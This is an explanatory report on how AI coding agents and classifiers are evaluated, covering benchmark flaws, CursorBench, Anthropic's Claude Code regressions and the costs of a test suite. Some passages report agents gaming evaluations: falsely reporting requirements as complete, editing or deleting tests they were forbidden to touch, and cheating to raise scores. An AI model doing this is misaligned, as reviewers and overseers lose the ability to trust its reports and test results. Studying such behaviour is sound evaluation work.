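Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, meaning that it wrongly passes far fewer patches. Elsewhere they give the same 81% for all grading errors, a different measure that also counts good patches that fail. FrontierCode's tasks are private, so outsiders can't easily check either claim.

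### Passing most tests but finishing few assignments

Agents can also pass many tests without completing the assignment. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark of 101 assignments in simulated software companies. The agent starts with a brief handoff and must collect the remaining requirements from 26 simulated colleagues and the company's records. Private tests then grade the agent's code, and an assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

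The assignments are large. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, and agents have eight hours. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments:

| Benchmark and model | Average credit or tests passed | Full success |
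|---|---|---|
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% of runs |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% of runs |
| SWE-CoWork, Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 assignments |
| SWE-CoWork, GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 assignments |
| SWE-CoWork, GPT-6 Astra given all requirements | Nearly 79% | 8 of 101 assignments |

The last row comes from an experiment in which the agent received the complete requirements at the start. Its test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but it completed no more assignments, so missing information was only part of the problem. With 101 assignments, though, the experiment could easily miss a true gain of a few percentage points in the completion rate.

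Full success is a demanding standard for large assignments. An agent that met each of an assignment's ten independent requirements 79% of the time would complete only about 9% of such assignments (0.79¹⁰). The standard is also sensitive to faults in the benchmark. One overly strict test among hundreds barely changes the share of tests passed, but it makes the assignment impossible to complete.

Claude Opus 5.5 usually asked the right colleague first, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% involved a requirement that the agent knew but didn't implement correctly.

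The agent's reports were unreliable too. Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. Cornelißen adds that agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly prohibited it. A reviewer who relied on the agent's summary, or on tests the agent could edit, would have missed such failures.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues, and real colleagues might answer differently or remind the agent about unfinished work. Agents can sometimes do well even when they have to get everything right. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested models on 56 simulated days of office work and counted a day as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, though 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The two benchmarks tested different work, so they don't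 show which kind of job is harder for the same agent.

### Should every leaderboard publish an audit trail?

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that no leaderboard should publish scores without an audit trail. The trail would cover how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and how the benchmark's makers checked for leaked solutions. It would also include the uncertainty in the scores and a second score for any cleaner subset of tasks.

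Ganhotra wants the same rules for companies' internal benchmarks, such as Cursor's CursorBench. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark. It didn't describe the tasks or give results for other companies' models, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the score means.

The strongest reason for an audit trail is that others could recalculate scores. OpenAI published the results of its two audits but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can exclude the faulty tasks and rescore models. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but one solves 40 of the 82 faulty tasks and the other solves ten. On the remaining 418 tasks, they would score 86% and 93%.

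A cleaner subset can still be misleading if the auditors looked for only some kinds of fault. For instance, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find lenient tests. Removing only the tasks it found would raise most models' scores but keep the tests that pass bad patches. Auditors should therefore also review successful attempts, as METR did, and record in the audit trail how they chose which attempts to review.

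If a list of unstated requirements is published, the next models may learn it in training, which would make the contamination worse. Private benchmarks such as FrontierCode would lose much of their protection if they published every criterion. ExpertCrowd-SWE compromises by publishing 24 tasks with their graders, and overall statistics for the rest. Its users still have to trust that the private tasks are as sound as the public ones, unless an outside auditor can inspect them confidentially.

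Audits also take a lot of work. For SWE-bench Pro, five engineers separately reviewed each of 286 tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. OpenAI says AI agents now make faults much easier to find, but its agents identified fewer broken tasks than its engineers did, especially among those with low-coverage tests.

These drawbacks justify different rules for different benchmarks. Maintainers can publish a private benchmark's review methods, error rates and margins of error without revealing its tasks. SWE-bench Verified's issues, fixes and tests are already public, so there is much less reason to withhold the verdict on each task.

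## How do makers of coding tools evaluate their own products?

Makers of coding tools test new versions on private tasks taken from their own programming work, compare versions among live customers, and use the product all day themselves. They disagree about whether that daily use can replace formal tests. In spring 2026, Anthropic's tests and staff both missed faults in Claude Code that users noticed.

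### How Cursor builds its benchmark

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent, and customers can choose Cursor's own models or other companies' models. Its staff found that scores on public benchmarks no longer matched what developers thought of the models. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of Cursor's models, gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, where the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. But the two were further apart on broader tests.

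Cursor built CursorBench from its engineers' own sessions with the agent. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), an essay about the benchmark, describes a tool called Cursor Blame that traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it. The request becomes the task, and the code the engineer submitted becomes the reference solution. This method may leave out some of the hardest requests, because there is no committed code to trace if an agent did so badly that the engineer gave up.

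The median CursorBench request has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks in the technical report. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Heloir Yan (2026), in *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain*, argues that a long description with a short solution tests whether a model can follow instructions, while a short description with a long solution tests whether it can work out what the developer wants.

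In one task, an engineer complains that a program reported failure after three attempts, although the second and third had succeeded. The engineer points the agent to about 35 lines of code and the production logs, and asks for a fix. The logs also contain warnings about unrelated services, which could mislead the agent. The cause is a bug in esbuild, a tool that converts the code into an older form of JavaScript. The converted code keeps the error from a failed attempt and raises it again after a later attempt succeeds.

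Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, describes two more tasks. One is a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to an error) followed by the word "fix". The other tests whether the agent questions the diagnosis when the user blames the wrong part of the program.

Cursor uses an agent as the grader because vague requests can have several good solutions. Unstated requirements pose the same difficulty for this grader as for FrontierCode. Cursor runs each model in a fixed copy of its live product, so the score measures the model and Cursor's harness together. It runs the whole set several times to reduce noise.

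#### Regular renewal

Cursor replaces or adds tasks every two to three months, according to the essay. By the third version, the median task was more than twice as large as in the first. Cursor's leaderboard lists the changes since then:

- **3.0** covered editing, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and fixing bugs.
- **3.1** added understanding a codebase, finding bugs, planning and code review.
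- **3.2** added following instructions and advanced use of tools.
- **4.0** added long tasks, such as investigations and managing running jobs.
- **4.1** revised the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time.

Renewing the tasks keeps them close to what developers now ask for, but scores from different versions can't be compared. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% at maximum effort on an earlier version, while its successor, Fable 5.2, scores 61.3% at the same setting on version 4.1, most likely because the tasks are harder.

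### What the current scores show

Version 4.1 appeared after 16 November 2026, when LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) still recorded version 4.0. The leaderboard lists 53 combinations of model and reasoning effort, with the average cost, tokens and steps per task beside each score. These are some of them:

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
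| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 | 136,000 | 73 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, high | 63.7% | $6.54 | 89,000 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 | 541,000 | 295 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 60.4% | $7.22 | 103,000 | 83 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 58.8% | $17.84 | 195,000 | 122 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, medium | 57.7% | $3.07 | 47,000 | 41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 55.0% | $8.64 | 49,000 | 127 |
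| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 | 90,000 | 110 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 | 345,000 | 166 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 | 40,000 | 100 |

The extra columns change which models look attractive. Raising Fable 5.2 from extra high to maximum effort adds 2.5 points but multiplies the cost by 2.7. On score and cost alone, only nine of the 53 combinations are on the Pareto frontier: all five settings of Haiku 5.5, the medium setting of Opus 5.5, and the top three settings of Gemini 4 Neon.

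Token counts are a poor guide to cost. Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort used 2.5 times as many tokens as the leader but cost about a ninth as much, because its tokens are cheaper. Lower effort doesn't always save money either. Gemini 4 Carbon used less than half as many tokens at low effort as at medium effort, but it cost more and scored lower. The higher cost is probably because it took 127 steps instead of 83, and the model processes the conversation again at each step.

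Cursor warns that small differences in score may not be meaningful. Its leaderboard doesn't include a margin of error or the number of tasks. Even with 500 tasks, a score of 60% from one run of each would have a margin of error of about four points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain.

### Checking the benchmark against live use

Cursor also runs A/B tests in which customers use different versions of its harness. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two measures of whether the agent did a good job:

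- **Keep Rate** is the share of the agent's changes that are still in the customer's code after a fixed time. A low rate suggests that people had to correct or replace the agent's work.
- **Reactions to the first answer** come from a language model that reads what the customer writes next. Moving on to another feature suggests success, while pasting in an error message suggests failure.

Customers sometimes delete good code because their plans have changed, but this should affect both groups in an A/B test equally. Hidden bugs are a bigger problem. If one version writes code that looks sound but contains more of them, customers may keep it and seem satisfied.

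In a live test, Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising long conversations, but dropped it because it made almost no difference to the agent's quality.

Cursor monitors failed tool calls to find faults that appear only at scale. It treats every unexplained error as a bug in the harness and sends an alert when a tool's rate of such errors passes a fixed limit. Other errors are normal, such as a model trying to open a file that doesn't exist. Cursor calculates the usual rate of these errors for each tool and model, and sends an alert when the rate rises well above it.

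#### Does the benchmark predict what users experience?

Cursor published its evaluation method in a post on 11 March 2026, with a chart that compares benchmark scores with live results. Cursor argues that its own benchmark, CursorBench, agrees with its live measures better than public benchmarks do. Heloir Yan considers the chart the most important part of the post, because public benchmarks have no product or users to check their rankings against.

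The argument is plausible, but the published evidence is hard to check. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* gives values read from the chart and says that lower live values are better. If both are right, users had a better experience with Haiku 4.5 than with GPT-5.4, even though Haiku 4.5 had a lower benchmark score. The essay's reading of the chart may be wrong. A comparison of the models is also fair only if Cursor assigned them to users at random, because people tend to give harder work to stronger models.

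Cursor also uses live A/B tests between versions of a model to help choose new evaluations and harder training problems, according to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026). For its Composer models, Cursor turns customers' interactions into training signals and can produce an improved version in about five hours. Before releasing each version, it runs CursorBench and other tests to catch regressions. This is a useful safeguard because a model trained on users' reactions can learn to please them without doing better work, as OpenAI found with its flattering ChatGPT update.

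### Can a company fairly test its competitors?

Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, objects that Cursor controls the tasks, the harness and the number of attempts it makes to improve a model's score. Cursor also makes models that compete with the others on the list. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to Cursor (2026), and Cursor trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceX's AI division.

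Cursor built Composer 2 by training an existing model, Kimi K2.5, and used CursorBench to keep that training close to its customers' work. Cursor reports that, in its own harness, the training raised the model's score by 25 points on CursorBench, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The larger gain on CursorBench is desirable if the benchmark represents customers' work well, but it could also mean that the model partly adapted to the habits of Cursor's engineers.

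A benchmark built from private tasks can still be contaminated by a leak inside the company. The technical report says that CursorBench completely avoids contamination because its tasks come from Cursor's own sessions. Cursor later disclosed that an old copy of its codebase had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, giving the model an unfair advantage. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that Cursor left the model's CursorBench scores out of the launch for this reason. Cursor also trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of data from its product, including developers' interactions with agents, so even without the leak, the model would have trained on work much like the benchmark's.

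The harness can also give some models an advantage. Heule and Katz say Cursor spends weeks adapting the harness to a new model when it gets early access. For example, OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. A model that has to use an unfamiliar method makes more mistakes and uses more tokens. A model's low score may therefore mean Cursor has spent less time adapting the harness to it.

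Little evidence suggests that Cursor simply ranks its own models first. Composer 2 scored below GPT-5.4 in March. Grok 4.7 is 22nd on the current list, with almost the same score as Haiku 5.5 at nine times the cost. When Fable 5 set its record, Cursor's staff suspected cheating and read the traces of the hardest tasks before accepting the result. Anthropic called Cursor an "unusually neutral judge" in a customer story, though it had reason to praise a test that its model had just won.

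The list also omits GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available. Its newest OpenAI model is GPT-5.6 Sol, and the leaderboard doesn't give a reason. IDC (2026) describes a dispute in which OpenAI could worry that its models' answers might help train a competitor, now that SpaceX controls both Cursor and Grok. IDC adds that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

Epoch AI republishes the scores but doesn't rerun the tests, so its page doesn't independently confirm them. The scores are most useful to someone choosing a model to use in Cursor, because they measure how each model performs there. A company that uses another harness has more reason to trust a test on its own repository.

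### From staff feedback to tests of single behaviours

Claude Code began without formal evaluations, and Anthropic improved it quickly using feedback from its employees and outside users. Anthropic then added tests for narrow qualities, such as concision and file edits, and later for more complex behaviour, such as over-engineering (writing more code or structure than a task needs). This order makes sense because a program can count words or check an edited file, while recognising over-engineering usually takes an LLM judge or a person.

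Anthropic says that feedback stops being enough when users report that an agent feels worse and the team can only guess whether they are right. After trying several ways of maintaining its tests, it found that the best was to have a dedicated team run the shared software while product teams and experts write most of the tasks. Bolt, another maker of coding tools, started evaluating its agent later, when many people were already using it. In three months it built a system that scans the agent's code for faults, has other agents try out the finished apps in a browser, and uses LLM judges to check whether the agent followed instructions.

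Google's engineers test how an agent works as well as what it produces. Mullen and Gunderman (2026) say in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* that teams often can't tell why a benchmark score has moved by a few points. They recommend adding small tests of single actions. For instance, one test could confirm that the agent asks a question when a request is unclear, and another that it runs the available checks after changing a build file, which controls how a program is assembled.

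Their code example asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View, California. The test passes if the agent used its web search tool, regardless of its reply. A failure points directly to something the team can change. But the agent could search and still give the wrong temperature, so the team needs to test the final answer too. It also needs questions that require no search, as in Anthropic's web search evaluation.

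Mullen and Gunderman suggest starting an evaluation with one recent mistake, such as an agent that declared a task finished without running the tests. If a task has one sensible approach, the test can require a particular action. If it has several, they recommend judging the outcome, as Anthropic does. They also advise against blocking a code change over one failed run, since an agent's results vary between runs. Instead, they track the pass rate over many runs.

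A team can also use a set of such tests to change the prompt automatically. A language model keeps rewriting the prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests check that nothing else has broken. The team should still try the new prompt on cases the model didn't use while rewriting it.

Cursor has similar tests alongside CursorBench. One checks that the agent answers a question without editing any code. Another checks how the agent responds to new instructions that interrupt it halfway through a task.

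### Do developers who use their own tool all day need tests?

Dogfooding is developers' daily use of their own product. The case for relying on it is strongest for coding tools because the people who build them are expert programmers, who can recognise a bad answer and often see one within minutes. Companies that train models also test them heavily on code before anyone builds a product on them.

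Product Growth's *How to Do AI Evals Step-by-Step with Real Production Data*, based on an interview with Husain and Shankar, partly accepts this. (Their evaluation course sponsored the episode.) It says a team might be able to build a coding app by using it intensively, but only because someone else has already done much of the testing. The newsletter rejects this approach for most other products. For example, a tenant asks a property manager's assistant for a flat whose bathroom isn't connected to the bedroom, and the assistant offers flats where it is. An engineer may not realise how much this matters to the tenant.

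Other developers see daily use as a source of tests. LangChain says in *How we build evals for Deep Agents* that its staff use its agents every day and treat each error as a chance to write an evaluation. Mullen and Gunderman would write formal tests only once an agent can do routine work on its own code, mainly to check that changes haven't made the agent worse.

### The Claude Code faults of spring 2026

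The report that Anthropic published on 23 April 2026 allows a check of these arguments, because Anthropic had both expert staff who used Claude Code and a set of formal tests. These are the three changes that had made the product worse:

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Avoid long waits that made the screen seem frozen | Users found the agent less intelligent |
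| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Make it faster to resume a session | A bug kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn |
| Limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Make the wordy Opus 4.7 more concise | Code quality fell |

The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

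#### Reasoning effort

Anthropic's tests detected weaker results from the change behind the first of the three problems, but Anthropic released it anyway. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore too harsh in saying that the company's evaluations and internal use caught none of the three.

Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the effort setting easier to change, but most people kept the medium default. Usage data alone could have misled the company into concluding that users were satisfied. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort as the default and chose an even higher setting for Opus 4.7.

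#### The lost reasoning

The bug in idle sessions is the clearest evidence against relying on staff to evaluate the product. It made Claude lose the reasoning behind its earlier edits, repeat itself and choose odd tools. It also stopped the product from reusing earlier computation, which probably made customers reach their usage limits sooner.

Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and accidentally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

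Staff may also have worked differently from some customers. The day after the report came out, the developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in a blog post about having 11 open sessions that had been idle for an hour or more, and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones. Even expert programmers can't find a bug that never appears in their version of the product.

Formal tests also missed the bug, because it appeared only after an unusual sequence of events. An ordinary software test could have caught it by simulating an hour's pause, sending two more messages and checking that the reasoning from the first was still there, but someone would have had to think of that case. A later experiment suggests that having a model review the code could also help. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty code changes and the related repositories to review, but Opus 4.6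 did not.

#### The shorter replies

The example of the length limits supports formal testing, provided the tests are broad enough. Anthropic found the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations.

A developer would struggle to notice such a change in daily work. If the figure means three percentage points, that is three more failures in every 100 tasks, on top of the usual variation. A formal test would need about 1,500 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the drop if the old and new prompts gave different results on 17% of tasks, as the two versions did in the support company's comparison. A test that measured only concision would probably have made the change look like an improvement.

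#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's remedies include having more of its staff use the exact version that customers have. It will run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and it will keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model. Changes that might reduce intelligence will also get a longer trial period and a gradual release. Anthropic's code review tool will be able to read related repositories, which Opus 4.7 needed to find the bug.

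Records of the agent's behaviour might also have helped. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching code before changing it towards editing it straight away. The audit can't prove which fault caused the shift, but it measured the kind of intermediate behaviour that Google recommends testing, and a team could track that behaviour across releases.

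The incident weakens the argument that model makers have already done the necessary testing. All three faults came from choices in the product built around the models, so even perfect tests of the models would have missed them. The incident doesn't show that daily use by staff is worthless, because nobody has counted the faults that Anthropic's staff caught before release. The case for daily use is weaker for most other products. For example, the engineers who build a property manager's assistant are not tenants looking for a flat, so they would miss faults that a programmer using a coding agent would see at once.

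## What would the two kinds of suite look like in one company?

The support company can test its ticket sorter on 3,000 messages for $1.50, so it can run the whole suite after every change. Testing its coding agent on 100 tasks, three times each, costs roughly $900 to $3,200. The company therefore needs a smaller coding suite for routine changes and saves the full one for big decisions.

### The sorter's suite

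The sorter labels each message Hardware, Software or Other, and flags possible reports of a security breach. Its suite has 2,700 random messages from the past three months and 300 confirmed breach reports, because 3,000 random messages would contain only about 15 breach reports. Some of the 300 have to come from sources other than the sorter's flags, such as phone calls and reviews of unflagged messages, because the sorter would score almost 100% on reports it had already flagged.

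A support specialist labels the messages without seeing the sorter's choice. Using each ticket's final queue as the label could repeat the sorter's mistakes, because staff may leave a doubtful ticket where the sorter put it. At 30 seconds a message, labelling takes 25 hours and costs far more than the model calls. A second specialist labels 200 of the messages to measure how often people disagree.

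Each message runs once, since new messages add more information than repeats. The grader is a few lines of code that compare the sorter's label with the specialist's. The company releases a new version if it meets four conditions:

- The 95% interval for the change in accuracy excludes a fall of more than 2 points.
- The new version misses at most 30 of the 300 breach reports.
- It raises false alarms on at most 1% of the random messages.
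- Its cost and p95 latency stay within the company's limits.

After the release, the company tracks how many tickets staff move to another queue, how the mix of labels changes and how many answers are malformed. The specialist also labels 50 live tickets a day, again without seeing the sorter's choice. Each month, 200 of these replace the oldest random messages in the suite. If the company redefines a category, the specialist has to relabel the affected messages.

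### The coding agent's suite

The support company takes its coding tasks from changes that its engineers recently merged. Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 such tasks in a guide to running evaluations automatically. The company builds 100, including 30 regression tasks that the agent normally solves and 70 harder ones. If an engineer needs two hours to write and check each task, the set takes 200 hours.

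hamel.dev describes a cheaper source of cases. The team behind GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, removed the code inside existing functions, had the model write it again, and ran the repository's tests. Such cases test whether a model can write a function, but not whether it can find a bug.

Each trial starts from the code as it was before the real change. Anthropic's example script deletes the checks from the agent's copy of the repository and grades with a separate copy, so the agent doesn't see them. The agent's copy still shares the repository's history, which contains the accepted solution, but the script only lets the agent read files, edit them and run the tests.

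The graders are hidden tests, the repository's own tests, a limit on which folders the agent may change, and scripts that check company policy. In Anthropic's example, an insurer's agent has to add logging to a page that shows the status of a claim. To shorten the agent's standing instructions, someone removes a line that forbids logging whole responses. The line looks unnecessary because other parts of the configuration already keep fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. The agent then logs a whole response, including an untagged text field with a customer's name and phone number. The policy script misses this because it checks only for tagged fields, but another check detects the response in the log and blocks the change to the instructions.

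The support company runs the 30 regression tasks once after every change to the agent's configuration. Anthropic's script blocks a change if any task fails, although the guide allows a lower threshold for a suite of this size. If an unchanged agent passes each task 98% of the time, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the 30 fails (1 − 0.98³⁰), so the strict rule would block nearly half of all harmless changes.

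The company therefore reruns each failed task twice and blocks the change only if the agent fails at least one of the reruns. This cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 2% and still blocks every change that completely breaks a task. But if a change lowers the pass rate on one task to 50%, the company has only a 38% chance of catching it.

The company runs the full suite of 100 tasks before it switches to a new model or makes another major change. A large drop in the score rules out the switch. If the scores are close, the company decides based on cost and a review in which engineers read 20 passing code changes from each version without knowing which version produced them. The review is needed because, as METR found, maintainers may reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

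Once the agent is in use, the company records how many of the agent's changes engineers merge, how much correction those changes need, and how many they later undo. After each production incident, the team responsible adds a task to the suite, as Anthropic recommends. Anthropic also suggests tracking how long adding the task takes, and comparing the regressions the suite catches with those that reach production.

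### What one run costs

With the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, a million tokens cost 10 cents as input and 50 cents as output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. Suppose the sorter uses 3,000 input tokens per message, mostly instructions and examples, and 400 output tokens, mostly reasoning. Each message then costs $0.0005, with $0.0003 for input and $0.0002 for output. Both companies charge half as much for batch jobs, which would lower the cost of a run from $1.50 to $0.75.

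Until the company has its own cost data for the coding agent, it can reasonably use the average costs on Cursor's benchmark, such as $3.07 per task for Gemini 4 Neon at medium effort and $10.51 for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Renting computers for the trials adds little, since 300 sessions of 20 minutes cost $36 in total at OpenAI's price for a container with 4 GB of memory.

The last column of this table assumes that single runs of the old and new versions give different results on 17% of cases, as in the company's earlier comparison:

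| Suite | Trials | Cost of one run | Smallest change it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter | 3,000 | $1.50 | 2.2 points of accuracy |
| Coding agent, regression tasks | 30 | $92–$315 | A task that the agent can no longer do |
| Coding agent, full suite | 300 | $921–$3,153 | 7–12 points |

The range for the full suite depends on why the results differ. If they differ only because of noise between runs, three trials per task lower the minimum detectable effect to about 7 points. If the versions consistently succeed on different tasks, repeating the tasks doesn't help and the minimum stays at about 12 points. Matching the sorter's 2.2 points would take 2,700 coding tasks and cost $8,300 to $28,400 per run, and engineers would have to write all those tasks first.

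Ten runs of the sorter's suite per working day cost $15. Running the full coding suite every night would cost between $336,000 and $1.15 million a year, while running it six times a year would cost $5,500 to $18,900. hamel.dev suggests that a team consider how much an evaluation costs, whether any of its cases still fail, and how much harm the error it checks for would do. By that reasoning, a regression suite that always passes should run less often unless it protects against a serious fault.

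Coding trials are also slow. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports averages from Artificial Analysis of 6.7 to 17.7 minutes per task for three combinations of model and harness in mid-2026. At those speeds, 300 trials take 34 to 89 hours if run one at a time, or one to three hours with 30 running at once.

These costs can change within weeks. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% three weeks after launching it, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). For the same number of tokens, the sorter's suite would have cost about $16 before that cut and $3.24 after it, compared with $1.50 on GPT-6 Luna. Large models are getting cheaper too, though less quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price per token 20% below Fable 5.1's.

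### Why the suites differ

| | Ticket sorter | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | One label | The repository after the agent's change |
| Source of truth | The company's definitions, as its specialists apply them | Tests that run the code, and the maintainers' standards |
| Cost per trial | $0.0005 | $3–$11 |
| Errors that matter | Missed breach reports; confusion between particular categories | Broken features, policy violations, false reports of success |
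| Tolerance for inconsistency | Low | Higher, if an engineer reviews each change |
| Usefulness of public benchmarks | Low | Moderate, for making a shortlist |
| Who can judge the output | A support specialist, in seconds | An engineer who knows the code, in minutes or hours |
| How a score becomes misleading | Common categories hide errors on rare ones; labels repeat the sorter's mistakes | Weak tests pass bad code; the model remembers a fix or tampers with the tests |

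**Unit judged.** The sorter outputs only a label each time, so the company can judge each label separately. Edits to a program depend on one another, so three correct edits can still leave it broken if a fourth is missing. The company therefore judges the repository as a whole and uses the trace to find what went wrong.

**Source of truth.** A login problem counts as Software only because the company defines it that way, so the right answer can change if the company changes the definition. A test can check whether people can log in again after a fix, but whether the code is good enough to keep still depends on the maintainers' standards.

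**Cost per trial.** The sorter calls a small model once per trial. On Cursor's benchmark, Fable 5.2 averages 77 steps per task at high effort, and costs 80 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5.

The sorter can make only a few kinds of mistake, so the company can count each kind and estimate the harm it does. An agent with access to a repository can cause damage that nobody anticipated, so its checks also cover files it had no reason to change.

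**Tolerance for inconsistency.** The sorter's label sends a ticket straight to a queue, and nobody asks for a second label. The coding agent can write two different fixes for a bug that are both right, and an engineer who gets a bad fix can reject it and run the agent again.

**Public benchmarks.** No public benchmark uses the company's categories, but many use the same programming languages and tools as its engineers. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* warns that the highest-scoring agent may not suit every kind of work, since an agent that explains a repository well may be worse at changing it.

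A specialist can label a message just by reading it, but an engineer reviewing the coding agent's change has to understand how it affects the rest of the program. The company can therefore have people review only a few of the agent's trials.

The sorter only returns a label, so it can't interfere with its grader. A coding agent can edit files and run commands, so it can cheat in ways that raise its score and make it misleading. Artificial Analysis therefore reports, for one of its benchmarks, how many attempts would have passed if they hadn't broken the rules.

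### Where the contrast breaks down

Some systems act like agents but handle as many cases as a classifier, and some systems that do a coding agent's work have to be evaluated with the statistics used for classifiers.

#### Support agents that act over many steps

Suppose the company lets its reply system book technicians and replace equipment. The system still answers thousands of customers, but the outcome is now a change in a database, which code can check. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, in which a customer support agent for a simulated financial company has to search about 700 documents and make the correct change to the customer's account. The average task involves 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026). GPT-5.2 solved 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 solved 37.4% in May.

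The cost of a trial also falls between those of the two suites. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so a test conversation of ten calls, each with 8,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, costs $0.19. A thousand conversations would cost about $190, plus the cost of a model to play the customers. That is too much to spend on every small edit, but affordable once a week.

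The delivery company DoorDash tests its support chatbot by having a model play the customer in scenarios based on real conversations, with simulated tools in place of the chatbot's real ones. The company used to send 1% of live traffic to a new version and read the conversations by hand. The simulation cut the time for this check from seven hours to five minutes, according to ZenML's *One-Click Simulation and Evaluation Platform for Support Chatbots* (2026).

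InfoQ (2026) reports that long, unprocessed event logs could mislead early releases of the chatbot. Engineers used the simulator to compare possible fixes, and added software that organises this history before the chatbot reads it. DoorDash says that hallucinations fell by 90% in simulation and that the result carried over to live conversations. This is good evidence that the simulation was realistic enough for that fault, but one successful change can't show how well the simulator predicts the effects of other changes.

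A support agent also needs to be more consistent than a coding agent whose work an engineer reviews, because the customer sees each reply immediately. If the agent passes a case to staff, hamel.dev recommends continuing the trace until the customer's problem is solved or the session ends. The company can then check whether the transfer was necessary and whether the agent gave the staff member enough information.

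#### Code review at high volume

An AI code reviewer reads proposed changes and comments on possible bugs. Like a coding agent, it needs to understand a repository, but each of its comments can be right or wrong, so the company should measure precision and recall. Suppose engineers propose 2,000 changes a month and the reviewer makes three comments on each. If half the comments are wrong and each takes two minutes to dismiss, the engineers lose 100 hours a month.

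The company can estimate recall by running the reviewer on old changes in which someone later found a bug. Precision is harder to measure, because a comment that matches no known bug may point to one that nobody has found. An engineer has to check such comments. The company can't just count the ones developers ignore as false alarms, because busy developers also ignore valid comments. DoorDash found that no single metric was enough to determine how far to trust its own AI reviewer.

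#### Coding agents that run unattended

A coding agent needs a different suite when it makes thousands of similar changes and nobody reads each one. DoorDash, for example, has more than 60,000 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) in roughly 623 repositories. It has built a system of several agents to automate removing old flags.

Suppose the support company wants an agent to remove 5,000 flags without review. If 1% of the removals break something, the agent will cause 50 faults. A test of 100 removals is too small to rule out that error rate, because an agent with it would complete all 100 without a fault 37% of the time. With 300 removals, the chance falls to 5%. The company should test 300 different flags once each rather than 100 flags three times, since both take 300 runs.

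Public benchmarks are less useful for such a narrow job, but a cheap model may be good enough. Haiku 5.5 at high effort costs $0.31 per task on Cursor's benchmark, so 300 trials at that rate would cost $93.

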